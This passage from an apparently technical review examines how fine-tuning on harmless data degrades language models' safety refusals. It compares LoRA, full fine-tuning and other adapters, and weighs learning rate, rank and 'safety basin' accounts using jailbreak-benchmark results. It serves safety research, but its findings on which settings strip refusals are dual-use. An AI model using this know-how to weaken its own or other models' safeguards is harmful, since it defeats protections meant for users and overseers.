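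A LoRA learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ therefore begins with steps of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ in the combined weights, close to those of full fine-tuning at 2 × 10⁻⁵. This helps explain why developers usually run LoRA at several times the learning rate of full fine-tuning. The relationship between the two learning rates isn't fixed, however, because once B has grown, changes in A also affect the combined weights, and the correction can grow faster than it did in the first step.

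LoRA methods differ from one another in much the same way. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) reviewed 64 studies of LoRA variants and found that 46 presented results at a fixed learning rate and only one tuned learning rate, batch size and rank together. They then compared ordinary LoRA with nine variants on mathematics, commonsense reasoning, programming and instruction following, using models from 0.6 to 13 billion weights and tuning the learning rate for each method.

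Nearly all the supposed advantages of the LoRA variants disappeared. For example, when Qwen3-0.6B was trained on mathematics with learning rates spanning a factor of 1,000, the best accuracies of all ten methods were within 0.84 points of each other. But the best learning rate differed between methods, and PiSSA's was about a tenth of ordinary LoRA's.

Lee and colleagues explain this by the curvature of the loss. In a steeply curved region, a large step overshoots the low point and can make the loss worse. According to classical theory, the best learning rate is inversely proportional to the curvature in the steepest direction:

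η_best ∝ 1/λ_max

Here λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. PiSSA starts training at a point where λ_max is much larger than for ordinary LoRA, so it needs smaller steps.

These experiments measured task performance, not safety, but they suggest another explanation for the SaLoRA results. Li and colleagues ran every adapter at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, and PiSSA was more harmful than LoRA for all four models at both rank 16 and rank 32. A learning rate that suits LoRA may be about ten times too high for PiSSA, so the extra harm could come from the learning rate rather than from PiSSA itself. Telling which is responsible would require testing PiSSA at a lower learning rate.

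### LoRA and full fine-tuning at equal accuracy

LoRA could also look safer because it has learned less. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which LoRA fell short of full fine-tuning on hard programming and mathematics tasks. Kalajdzievski found that forgetting follows the training loss regardless of rank. If that is right, a LoRA model that has learned less may have no advantage over a fully fine-tuned model whose training ended early.

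Aliev and colleagues come closest to removing this problem. To check whether their screening method also works after full fine-tuning, they trained Llama-3-8B with both low-rank adaptation and full fine-tuning on BoolQ, ARC, CommonsenseQA (commonsense questions) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning). The two kinds of training reached almost the same accuracy on each task. The harmful rates are for responses to 700 BeaverTails prompts, as judged by that dataset's own moderation model.

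| Task | Accuracy, full | Accuracy, LoRA | Harmful rate, full | Harmful rate, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 87.2% | 87.2% | 8.9% | 18.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.1% | 81.7% | 10.6% | 20.0% |
| ARC | 86.8% | 86.5% | 7.3% | 8.6% |
| PIQA | 87.5% | 87.8% | 31.4% | 40.0% |
| Average | 85.7% | 85.8% | 14.6% | 21.8% |

Full fine-tuning was safer than LoRA on all four tasks, and on three of them the gap was 8 to 10 points, more than three standard errors. Taken at face value, this is the best evidence that LoRA damages safety more for the same amount of learning.

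However, the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs for full fine-tuning are not reported, so its advantage may come from gentler settings. All four tasks also have very short answers, which can distort the harmful rate.

The LoRA figures are also inconsistent with others in the same paper. After LoRA training on ARC, the harmful rate on the same benchmark is 41.7% in the main results but 8.6% here, although accuracy is nearly identical. For BoolQ, it is 9.7% in the main results and 18.6% here. Whatever their cause, these differences are at least as large as the gaps between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

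### What would a matched comparison hold fixed?

The three comparisons on harmless data reach three different conclusions, and each leaves at least one important condition unmatched or unreported.

| | Kim and colleagues | Qi and colleagues | Aliev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Dolly | Alpaca | Four short-answer tasks |
| Harmful answers, full | 15.96% | 23.6% | 14.6% |
| Harmful answers, LoRA | 3.72% | 25.2% | 21.8% |
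| Learning rate, full | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Not reported |
| Learning rate, LoRA | Not reported | 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Same batch size? | Not reported | Yes (16) | Not reported |
| Same task performance? | Not shown | Not measured | Yes |

A matched comparison would start both methods from the same model and use the same examples, system prompt, effective batch size and number of epochs, so that both take the same number of update steps. Each method should be tested over its own range of learning rates, from one where it barely learns the task to one where task performance starts to suffer.

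For every run, the researcher would record the harmfulness rate and the loss on held-out examples of the task, then plot one against the other. LoRA would be safer if its models were less harmful than fully fine-tuned models with the same held-out loss. By comparing whole curves, the researcher would not have to decide which pair of learning rates is fair to compare. The curves would also show whether the answer depends on the amount of learning. For instance, LoRA might be safer after light training but not after heavy training.

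The training data should have free-text answers, and each setting needs several seeds and a test on harmless prompts.

None of the comparisons above meets all these conditions, but an experiment that did would require fairly little compute. Five learning rates, two methods and three seeds make 30 training runs. Kim and colleagues report that one epoch on Dolly takes about 45 minutes on two workstation graphics cards. At that speed, 30 runs of three epochs each would take less than three days, plus testing time.

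## Do the type of adapter, its rank and its placement matter?

In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) collected the settings files of 49,982 adapters from Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, and found that 96% used LoRA, most often at rank 4, 8 or 16. They then trained 264 models to compare LoRA with IA³, prompt tuning and P-tuning, which are much rarer.

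### How the other adapters work

IA³ multiplies some of the model's internal signals by learned numbers. In its standard form it trains three vectors per layer. Two of them scale the keys and values, which are signals inside the attention layers, and the third scales signals in the feed-forward part of the layer. If a weight matrix W receives the input x and l is the learned vector, the new output is

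h′ = l ⊙ (W · x)

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. This has the same effect as multiplying each row of W by one number. IA³ can therefore strengthen or weaken features the model already computes, but unlike LoRA it can't build new ones from the layer's input. It also trains far fewer numbers. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, IA³ trains 4,096 and LoRA at rank 4 trains 32,768.

Prompt tuning leaves every weight alone. It puts v trained vectors, known as virtual tokens, in front of the user's text:

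input = [p₁, …, p_v, x₁, …, x_n]

The model processes these vectors as if they were words, though they don't have to match any real word. Training adjusts only the p's. P-tuning also trains virtual tokens, but it produces them with a small extra network.

IA³'s multipliers start at one, so the model initially behaves exactly like the original, as it does with LoRA. Prompt tuning usually starts with random vectors, which add meaningless input before every request until training makes them useful.

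### Results for four models

Taraghi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-7B. They used about 20,800 examples from each of two cleaned conversation datasets, UltraFeedback and UltraChat. Some runs used ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Others used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favor the better one. The study covered six combinations:

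| Training | Dataset | Learning rate | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | UltraFeedback | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| Supervised | UltraChat | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| Supervised | UltraFeedback | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 |
| Supervised | UltraFeedback | 10⁻³ | 5 |
| DPO | UltraFeedback | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 |
| DPO | UltraFeedback | 10⁻³ | 5 |

Every combination was run three times with each adapter and model, except that technical problems prevented DPO runs on Gemma. All LoRA runs used rank 4 and α = 16.

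The safety score is the share of answers to the 330 HEx-PHI requests that Llama Guard 2 labelled safe. Before fine-tuning, it was 93.9% for Llama, 92.1% for Gemma, 83.9% for Qwen and 55.2% for Mistral, whose developers describe no safety training. Across the 235 fine-tuned models in the final analysis, the score fell by an average of 2.58 points, a drop that was not statistically significant.

Adapters differed widely around that average. IA³ did significantly better than both prompt-based methods, and LoRA did significantly better than P-tuning. IA³ also had the most consistent effect, with a standard deviation of 3.08 points, compared with 10.88 for P-tuning. Among the base models, Qwen improved slightly on average, Mistral's results varied the most (a standard deviation of 14.81), and only Gemma became significantly less safe.

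The order of the adapters by unsafe rate doesn't seem to depend on which model judges the answers. When GPT-4.1 relabeled 19,800 answers from the five-epoch supervised runs at the low learning rate, the order stayed the same, and each adapter's unsafe rate was within 3.3 points of the rate from Llama Guard's labels.

LoRA's good result is weaker evidence that it preserves refusals. In those five-epoch runs, LoRA raised the safety score by an average of 4.9 points across the four models. Llama, Qwen and Gemma generally stayed close to their starting scores under LoRA, so most of the gain probably came from Mistral. If the other three hadn't changed, Mistral would have gained about 20 points. A model with little safety training may pick up some caution from UltraFeedback's highly rated answers. When Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-v0.3 with LoRA on Alpaca at ten times the learning rate,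 it became much more harmful.

### Did learning rate and epochs really matter so little?

Taraghi and colleagues found no consistent effect of learning rate or epochs on safety and concluded that both matter less than the choice of adapter and base model. Their evidence is fairly narrow. They compared one epoch with five only for supervised training on UltraFeedback at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. They compared learning rates only at five epochs, using two values that differ by a factor of 50. They also pooled all four adapters in both comparisons, although a learning rate that suits one adapter may be far too low for another.

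A learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ is very low for LoRA. With these settings, the first update moves each combined weight only about a twelfth as far as full fine-tuning would at the same rate. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) reports that the α that gives LoRA the lowest loss at this learning rate is at least 256, sixteen times the value used here. At 10⁻³, LoRA's first steps are about four times as large as those of full fine-tuning at 2 × 10⁻⁵. The study of four adapters has no results for learning rates between these two, which many developers use. For example, *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) uses a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, following what it describes as the most popular LoRA settings.

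The low learning rate may also explain why IA³ looked so stable. After five epochs of IA³ at 2 × 10⁻⁵, the models' average accuracy and bias scores on 15,876 questions that test for social bias were the same as before fine-tuning, to three decimal places. The IA³ models had probably learned very little, so their safety scores were unlikely to change much. At the same learning rate, LoRA lowered accuracy by about six points on questions where the right answer was "unknown".

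Prompt tuning may have the opposite problem. If its virtual tokens started out random and the low learning rate barely moved them, some of the measured safety loss would come from the random tokens rather than from training. The study did not test the models with untrained virtual tokens, which would show whether this happened.

The researchers also removed 29 models before the analysis. Ten produced invalid numbers when generating text, and six of those came from DPO at the high learning rate. The other 19 had become so bad at conversation that their safety scores meant little; quality fell by up to 85%. Removing such models is reasonable, but it hides the worst effects of the training settings. If a high learning rate ruins some models and leaves others intact, an analysis of only the intact ones will understate its effect.

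Llama with prompt tuning has the most models missing from the analysis, at least 15 of 18. The finding that Llama is stable under every adapter is therefore based on at most three prompt-tuned models.

The effect of the exclusions can be estimated for prompt tuning. The published safety loss is 6.3 points for the five-epoch supervised runs at the low learning rate. The GPT-4.1 check covered the same setting and apparently kept every run. In that check, Llama Guard labelled 28.8% of answers unsafe, compared with an average of 18.7% before fine-tuning, a loss of about 10 points.

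Some results support the researchers' conclusion. The higher learning rate significantly lowered accuracy on the social-bias questions, so it clearly changed the models' behavior, yet the surviving models showed no consistent change in safety. But the study included no full fine-tuning runs, so its results can't contradict the strong learning-rate effect that Qi and colleagues found when they trained all of Llama-2's weights.

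A low learning rate may not be enough to keep a model safe. Taraghi and colleagues trained another 96 models on CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 harmless programming tasks, all at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Safety fell significantly overall and in nine of the eleven categories of harm. This time they did not exclude models that conversed poorly, so such models may account for part of the drop.

### More virtual tokens, higher ranks

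The researchers tested whether their results depended on the adapters' settings by varying those settings in five-epoch supervised runs on UltraFeedback at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The table shows the change in safety score, averaged over the four base models.

| Adapter | Setting | Change in safety score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Rank 4 | +4.9 |
| LoRA | Rank 8 | +6.1 |
| LoRA | Rank 16 | +7.1 |
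| Prompt tuning | 20 virtual tokens | −6.3 |
| Prompt tuning | 50 virtual tokens | −8.2 |
| Prompt tuning | 100 virtual tokens | −13.2 |
| P-tuning | 20 virtual tokens | −15.3 |
| P-tuning | 50 virtual tokens | +2.3 |
| P-tuning | 100 virtual tokens | +2.6 |
| IA³ | Scales queries, values and feed-forward | +1.0 |
| IA³ | Scales keys, values and feed-forward | +0.9 |

Taraghi and colleagues conclude that these settings change the size of the effects but not the general pattern. The P-tuning results are hard to reconcile with that conclusion. P-tuning was the least safe method with 20 virtual tokens, the setting in the main study, but did slightly better than IA³ with 50. The difference between the two P-tuning settings is more than 17 points, which is larger than the gap between LoRA and prompt tuning in the main study's settings. P-tuning's poor reputation may therefore come from one unlucky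 choice of token count.

For prompt tuning, safety seems to get steadily worse as the prompt gets longer, but the 20-token figure leaves out the collapsed models, and the researchers don't mention removing any from the results for longer prompts. If the safety loss at 20 tokens is really about 10 points, the steady trend disappears.

No pairwise difference between settings was statistically significant, but the comparison included only four base models. With four pairs, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test can't give a p-value below 0.125, however large the differences are, so it could not have found a significant one.

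### How rank changes the effective learning rate

LoRA became slightly safer as the rank rose from 4 to 16. The higher rank itself may not be the cause, because the size of the updates could have changed too. LoRA multiplies its correction BA by α/r. Without the division by r, doubling the rank would roughly double the correction, because twice as many terms would contribute to it, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains. Dividing by r cancels that growth, so a developer who keeps α fixed can change the rank without retuning the learning rate. Many developers instead set α equal to the rank, which keeps the multiplier at 1 and lets the correction grow with the rank.

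Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, worked out how much this matters. Write s for the multiplier α/r and n for the width of the layer. They assume LoRA's usual starting values and an optimizer that, much like AdamW, moves every entry by the same amount. One update then changes the layer's output in proportion to the larger of

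η · s · r  and  η² · s · r · n

If α is fixed, s · r is constant, so the change doesn't depend on the rank. If α equals the rank, s is 1 and quadrupling the rank quadruples the change. In wide layers, halving the learning rate η offsets this increase, because the second term dominates and contains η². The researchers tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B at many learning rates. The best learning rate fell as the rank rose when s was constant, and stayed about the same when s was 1/r.

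Taraghi and colleagues kept α at 16, so the multiplier was 4, 2 and 1 at ranks 4, 8 and 16. By this rule, the effective learning rate stayed about the same, so their comparison mostly isolates the effect of rank, although each weight still moves about half as far in the first update at rank 16 as at rank 4. The two-point gain is small, and if it comes mostly from Mistral, it may only show that a higher rank lets a poorly aligned model learn more from good examples.

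Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared ranks 16 and 64, with α equal to the rank and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for both. The rank-64 adapters therefore trained as if at double the learning rate of the rank-16 ones, so if the rank-64 models were more harmful, the larger updates could be responsible rather than the rank. They report only the average and standard deviation over their four LoRA configurations, not separate results for each rank. Harmfulness varied most for the Qwen models trained on ARC and BoolQ, where the judge was unreliable.

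*SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for text-to-image models, found the opposite of the results for ranks 4 to 16. It tested the same three ranks, and higher ranks led to a greater loss of safety after harmless fine-tuning. Image generators have quite different safeguards from chat models, so this is only a reason for caution about the small gain in the table.

A very low rank is unlikely to protect refusals by itself. Li and colleagues tested adapters of several ranks and found that LoRA disturbs the features Llama-2 uses to recognize harmful prompts. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) finds that a rank-1 adapter is enough to add refusals to reasoning models that lack them. If rank 1 is enough to add refusals, a rank-4 adapter has enough capacity to remove them.

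### Which layers should the adapter change?

There is less evidence on placement than on rank. Switching IA³ from queries to keys changed the average safety score by less than 0.1 points, but IA³ had almost no effect at that learning rate anyway. Vishnubhotla and colleagues adapted either the query and value matrices or all the linear layers, but the averages they published combine the two placements. Even separate results would not isolate the effect of placement, because adapting all the linear layers also changes many more weights at every step.

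Which layers an adapter modifies may matter more than which type of matrix. Taraghi and colleagues explain why Gemma lost the most safety by citing earlier work that found the neurons behind its safe behavior mainly in the first and last layers. In Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, those neurons were mostly in the deeper layers. If this explanation is right, the safest place for an adapter differs from model to model, and leaving the last layers unchanged would protect Mistral better than Gemma. Training the same adapter on only the early, middle or late layers would test this, but neither study of harmless fine-tuning did so.

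## Why would larger weight changes damage safety before task skill?

A higher learning rate, more update steps or a larger adapter scaling can each move the weights farther from their original values. That alone doesn't explain why a model would lose refusals while still improving at its new task. One explanation is that refusals survive only within a limited distance of the original weights, while other abilities survive over a longer one. In two rival explanations, the loss depends on the direction in which the weights move, or on how much the model's answers change, rather than on distance.

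### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, tested the effect of distance without any fine-tuning. They took four aligned models (Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5) and changed their weights at random. For each layer i with weights θᵢ, they drew a random direction dᵢ and rescaled it to the length of that layer's weights:

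d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) · ‖θᵢ‖

They then tested the model with weights θ + α · d̂ at a range of α values. An α of 0.1 changes each layer's weights by 10% of their norm, so results from different models are comparable. At each value, they ran the model on the first 80 AdvBench prompts and measured the attack success rate (ASR) by keyword matching.

The ASR barely changed near the original weights but rose abruptly farther out. Peng and colleagues call the flat region the safety basin. All four models had one, though its width and depth varied, and Llama-2-13B's was wider than Llama-2-7B's. The basin also appeared when Llama Guard 2 judged the answers and when the prompts came from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta.

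Other abilities declined more gradually than safety. The researchers shifted Llama-2's weights along one random direction and tested the model on algebra, US history and foreign policy questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Accuracy did not drop suddenly, and small shifts sometimes raised it slightly.

In the published sample answers, Llama-2 at α = −0.25 correctly added up a company's spending over two years but also began a tutorial on computer viruses. At α = +0.25, it refused to write the tutorial but failed to do the sum. These are single answers, but they suggest that weight changes in some directions damage task skill before safety.

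The step may look sharper than it is. Because the tests always used the model's most probable next token, and a refusal often depends on the first few words, a small shift in probability can turn a whole answer from refusal to compliance. At the extremes (|α| above 0.4), the model stops writing fluent text, and keyword matching counts gibberish as a successful attack. The tests were also about 0.05 apart in α, so a gradual change over a smaller range would look sudden.

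To compare models, Peng and colleagues averaged 100 minus the ASR over the tested range, so a higher score means a deeper or wider basin. Llama-3 scored highest, followed by Llama-2, Mistral and Vicuna. Llama-3's score rose from 81.1 with no system prompt to 90.4 with Llama-2's default system prompt, which asks for safe answers.

It is unclear whether this score predicts the damage from harmless data. Li and colleagues' LoRA results on Alpaca roughly match the ranking. But after LoRA training on Dolly, Llama-3-8B was far more harmful than Llama-2, though the two results come from separate studies. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned only on data that included harmful examples, and followed the model along the straight line from its original weights to its final, unsafe ones. Any such line has to leave the basin somewhere, so these tests can't show that distance caused the damage.

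### Noise, drift and averaging

Kim and colleagues similarly added Gaussian noise to the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat and measured ASR and usefulness. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.004 eliminated the model's safety behavior, while its usefulness declined only slowly. If a typical weight is about 0.02, this noise changes a layer by about 20% of its length. That is close to the α of −0.25 at which the same model began to write the virus tutorial.

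They also plotted the loss around the original weights and found that the surface was wide and smooth for harmless prompts, but narrow and steep for harmful ones. They take this to mean that safety knowledge sits in a small part of the model and is easier to disturb.

In both noise experiments, the researchers changed the weights directly, so those changes caused the loss of safety. But training changes weights differently than noise does. For fine-tuned models, Kim and colleagues report a positive correlation between weight drift and ASR. Models that drift farther have usually trained at a higher learning rate or for longer, and may have learned more from the data. Any of these differences could produce the correlation.

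Averaging the weights is a better test. Write θ₀ for the original weights and θ_ft for the fine-tuned ones. Their weighted average is

θ_mix = λ · θ₀ + (1 − λ) · θ_ft

Setting λ = 0.5 moves the model halfway back toward its original weights, which halves the size of the weight change but keeps its direction. Kim and colleagues write that this weight "reduced ASR by less than 3%", which in context must mean to below 3%. The ASR after standard training on Dolly was 15.96%, so if they started from that model, halving the weight change removed more than four-fifths of the harmful answers. A basin would produce this pattern, because most of the damage would occur in the second half of the weight change.

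The averaged model stayed about as useful, but usefulness was again measured as general ability rather than performance on the training data. Moving halfway back to the original weights may also have removed much of what the model learned from Dolly.

### A distance penalty that barely helped

If the size of the weight changes alone determined how much safety was lost, penalizing it during training should protect refusals. Kim and colleagues tried this with an l2 penalty, which adds the squared size of the weight changes to the training loss.

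| Training data | ASR, standard | ASR, l2 penalty | MT-Bench, standard | MT-Bench, l2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 15.96% | 14.42% | 4.46 | 3.81 |
| Alpaca | 18.46% | 18.46% | 4.98 | 4.13 |

The difference on Dolly was 8 answers out of 520, well within chance, and there was no difference on Alpaca. Usefulness fell in both cases, so the penalty did change the training.

This evidence against the distance account is weaker than it looks, because Kim and colleagues report neither the strength of the penalty nor how far the penalized models moved. If the penalty was too weak to shorten the distance much, the result doesn't test the distance account. If it did shorten the distance, the direction of the weight changes may explain why the penalty failed. An l2 penalty treats every direction alike, so it mostly suppresses movement where the training data produce weak gradients, while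 the weights still move where the gradients are strong. If refusals are most fragile in the directions where Dolly and Alpaca produce the strongest gradients, the penalty would do little to protect them.

How often the weights are corrected could also matter. Kim and colleagues' remedy blends the weights with a running average during training. The ASR was 2.70% when they applied it at every step and 12.12% when they applied it at every fifth step. Frequent small corrections may keep the model from ever leaving the basin. But correcting less often also means correcting less in total, so this comparison can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of strength.

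The size of the noise is another reason to doubt that distance alone explains the loss of safety. In the Alpaca run at the officially recommended settings, steps in random directions would have moved each weight by about 0.0004, a tenth the size of the noise that removed safety. Yet the model became much more harmful. Unless most of the steps pointed the same way, fine-tuning did more damage per unit of distance than noise does.

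High-dimensional geometry explains how this can happen. According to *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B stays safe on AdvBench, with an average score of at least 0.9, under noise with a standard deviation of 0.003. From this, the paper derives a minimum level of safety for any fine-tuned model, depending on how far it has moved. A general result for Gaussian noise has this form:

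Φ⁻¹(safety after) ≥ Φ⁻¹(safety before) − ‖θ_ft − θ₀‖ / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and both safety levels are averages over noisy copies of the model. If the starting safety level is 90% and σ = 0.003, the guaranteed level is 61% at a total distance of 0.003 and 4% at 0.009.

Ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights much farther. If seven billion weights each change by 0.0004, the total distance is about 33. The noise moves them a total distance of about 250 and does almost no harm. So a model can stay safe over a long distance in nearly every random direction and still have no guarantee of safety beyond a hundredth of a unit in the worst direction. The noise experiments describe typical directions, but fine-tuning doesn't move the weights in a random direction.

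### Movement in particular directions

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, compared two directions of weight change in Llama-2. The alignment direction runs from the base model, before safety training, to the aligned one. They obtained the harmful direction by fine-tuning on harmful examples. The model stayed safe over a large range when they moved its weights along the alignment direction, but quickly lost its safety when they moved them along the harmful one. They call this a narrow safety basin. Like the noise tests, this experiment changes the weights directly, and it shows that weight changes of equal size can have very different effects on safety.

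The harmful direction was almost perpendicular to the alignment direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.0006, where 1 means identical directions), so the model doesn't seem to lose safety by moving back toward the base model. But in a space with millions of dimensions, nearly any two unrelated directions are close to perpendicular, so this measurement doesn't distinguish harmful directions from harmless ones.

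Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned models with a penalty on all movement perpendicular to the alignment direction. Most of their experiments mixed harmful examples into the data. With only harmless data, their method gave a harmful rate of 1.6%, compared with 2.4% for ordinary LoRA training, a gap too small to show a benefit. If the alignment direction is a single line, their penalty covers practically every direction, which makes it hard to distinguish from a plain l2 penalty.

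*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* follows harmless fine-tuning itself. The study built a danger direction by fine-tuning a model on harmful answers, and a safety direction by preference training on safe ones. Moving the weights along the danger direction steadily reduced safety, and moving them along the safety direction increased it. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples and calculated, at each step t, how far the weights had moved along each direction:

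p(t) = ⟨θₜ − θ₀, V / ‖V‖⟩

where V is the direction and the brackets stand for the inner product.

Movement along the danger direction grew throughout training, while movement along the safety direction stayed near zero. In the first phase of safety loss, the projection onto the danger direction rose from 0 to about 6, while the safety score, which comes from a reward model, fell only from about 5 to 4. In the second phase, the projection grew more slowly, but the score dropped below 1. The researchers interpret this as the model leaving a safety basin.

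The steering test is an intervention, but the evidence from the Dolly run is only correlational. The Dolly training and the training that defined the danger direction both taught the model to imitate written answers, while the safety direction came from preference training. Some of the shared movement may therefore reflect the training method or a general habit of answering, rather than anything specific to danger. A useful control would be a direction from fine-tuning on different harmless answers. If Dolly training moved the model just as far along that direction, the danger direction would explain less.

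There is some evidence that the direction has practical consequences. The same paper scores each training example by whether one update on it points more toward danger than toward safety. It reports that in three models these scores track how much training on the examples damages safety, and that the scores carry over from LoRA to full fine-tuning. Choosing examples by score changes the direction of training, so this is closer to a causal test than observing how the weights drift in one run. It can't rule out that high-scoring examples also differ in other ways, such as format.

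### Changes in the model's answers

Weights matter only through the answers they produce, and different weight changes can lead to the same answers. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, therefore looked at the model's output distribution, meaning the probabilities it gives to possible answers. They measured how far this distribution had moved on the new task, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

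KL = E[log π₀(y|x) − log π(y|x)]

Here π₀ is the original model, π is the fine-tuned one, x is a prompt from the new task and y is an answer drawn from the original model. The divergence is zero if each answer has the same probability under both models, and it grows as the fine-tuned model assigns less probability to answers the original would give.

Much of their evidence comes from a small network that classified pictures of digits and clothing. They fine-tuned it to tell odd digits from even ones and checked how much it forgot about clothing. Across about 500 models per training method, covering 15 learning rates, the KL divergence explained 96% of the variance in forgetting, while three measures of weight change explained only 34 to 58%.

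Any even digit counted as a correct answer for a picture of an even digit, so many sets of labels were equally correct. When they trained the network on the correct labels closest to its original predictions, it forgot less than with any other method they tried. In this small setting, the choice of correct answers changed how much the network forgot, even though the task stayed the same.

For language models, the relationship was weaker. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry or tool use while varying the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. The KL divergence explained 71% of the variance in forgetting on six benchmarks, which cover knowledge, common sense, programming and following instructions. None of the benchmarks contains harmful requests, so the study doesn't show that the KL divergence predicts the loss of refusals.

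*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) included two safety tests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, but averaged their results with those for other abilities. Across the paper's models, methods and tasks, KL divergence and forgetting had a correlation of 0.52, so KL divergence accounted for about 27% of the variance in forgetting. When Qwen-2.5-1.5B was trained on its own correct answers, a KL of 25.0 came with a drop of 3.0 points after training on instruction following, while a KL of only 3.0 came with a drop of 14.0 points after training on MMLU. A small change in the answers on one task can evidently accompany a large loss on others.

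The best evidence that this account applies to refusals is that Fraser and colleagues saw a small safety loss after fine-tuning on self-written answers, which requires little change in the output distribution. But the weights may also have moved less, so the result fits the distance account too.

### What each account predicts

The three accounts overlap, since a larger weight change usually also changes the answers more. They do lead to different expectations about training settings.

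| If the loss of safety depends on | Learning rate | Epochs | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the original weights | Little loss up to some rate, then a steep rise | More loss while the weights keep moving away | Safer only if the weights move less far |
| Movement in harmful directions | More loss at a higher rate, but mainly with data that pull in those directions | More loss while the data keep pulling the same way | No safer if the adapter can move in those directions |
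| Change in the model's answers | No effect if the answers change equally | More loss as the answers keep changing | No safer if the answers change equally |

The basin suggests that safety loss follows an S-shaped curve as learning rate increases. If the basin had one sharp edge, most models should be either nearly safe or completely unsafe, but all eight Alpaca runs that varied learning rate and batch size fell in between. The basin may instead have a different edge for each request, so that a model loses difficult refusals early and easy ones late, and its overall safety declines gradually.

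Rounding can also create a threshold. Shenfeld and colleagues found that very small updates can be lost when a model trains in bfloat16, a compact number format. Near a weight of 0.02, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding erases a change of 0.00002 unless the software keeps a more precise copy of the weights. A low learning rate may then protect refusals partly because many weights never change.

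The direction account is hard to reconcile with the Alpaca runs. If the data steadily pull the weights in a harmful direction, many small steps should do as much damage as fewer large ones that cover the same total distance. But the higher learning rate did more harm even where the weights could not move as far. The account could still hold if the pull weakens as the model learns the data, so that later steps add little damage.

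If the damage depends on how much the model's answers change, a low learning rate helps only when the model learns less or finds a solution closer to its original answers. Chen and colleagues compared learning rates of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵. The lower rate caused less forgetting, but the model never performed the task as well as it did at the higher rate, even when they extended training from two epochs to ten. This supports the account for forgetting in general. Kim and colleagues' safer models, trained for longer at low rates, seem to contradict it, but they may have learned less from Dolly.

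None of the accounts easily explains why harmfulness fell in later epochs for the newer Llama and Qwen models. The distance account could explain it if the weights moved back toward the basin as the learning rate decayed. The direction account could explain it only if later updates undid some of the harmful movement. The output account could explain it only if the models' answers moved back toward the originals while task accuracy kept rising, which is possible if the early epochs changed much more than the task required.

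All three accounts imply that LoRA's low rank doesn't protect safety by itself. Any of them could explain why LoRA and full fine-tuning did about equal harm on Alpaca at the same batch size, because Qi and colleagues didn't report how much either method changed the weights or the answers.

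## How far can careful settings alone reduce the loss?

Kim and colleagues are the most optimistic about how much safety loss careful settings can prevent. They argue that the loss often comes from poor optimization choices rather than an inherent trade-off between learning a task and staying safe. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and two smaller, newer models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Microsoft's Phi-3. They trained each model on Dolly with their default settings and again with the best settings from their search over learning rate, batch size, gradient accumulation and epochs. Each cell in the table below gives the default result, then the tuned one.

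| Test | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Phi-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, harmful answers | 15.96% → 4.62% | 63.46% → 13.27% | 49.04% → 18.27% |
| SafetyInstruct, harmful answers | 8.6% → 5.0% | 30.6% → 6.2% | 14.9% → 2.0% |
| RealToxicityPrompts, toxic answers | 5.66% → 6.37% | 6.84% → 3.54% | 9.43% → 5.66% |
| WildJailbreak, harmful answers | 57.50% → 48.85% | 83.10% → 66.70% | 79.95% → 65.65% |
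| WildJailbreak, harmless prompts answered | 80.48% → 74.76% | 88.57% → 80.00% | 82.86% → 77.62% |
| TruthfulQA score | 32.58 → 37.22 | 32.45 → 42.61 | 37.27 → 40.59 |

SafetyInstruct is another set of harmful instructions, and RealToxicityPrompts contains text that can lead a model into toxic language.

The tuned settings removed 63 to 79% of the harmful answers on AdvBench, where the requests are plain, but only 15 to 20% on WildJailbreak, where the requests are disguised. On AdvBench, Qwen's harmful answers fell from 330 to 69 out of 520, a drop far too large to be chance.

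### How did the researchers choose the tuned settings?

Kim and colleagues don't explain how they picked the "best tuned" models, and they don't list the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs those models used. Their plots of the search show the attack success rate next to the MT-Bench score, so they probably knew how safe each setting was when they chose.

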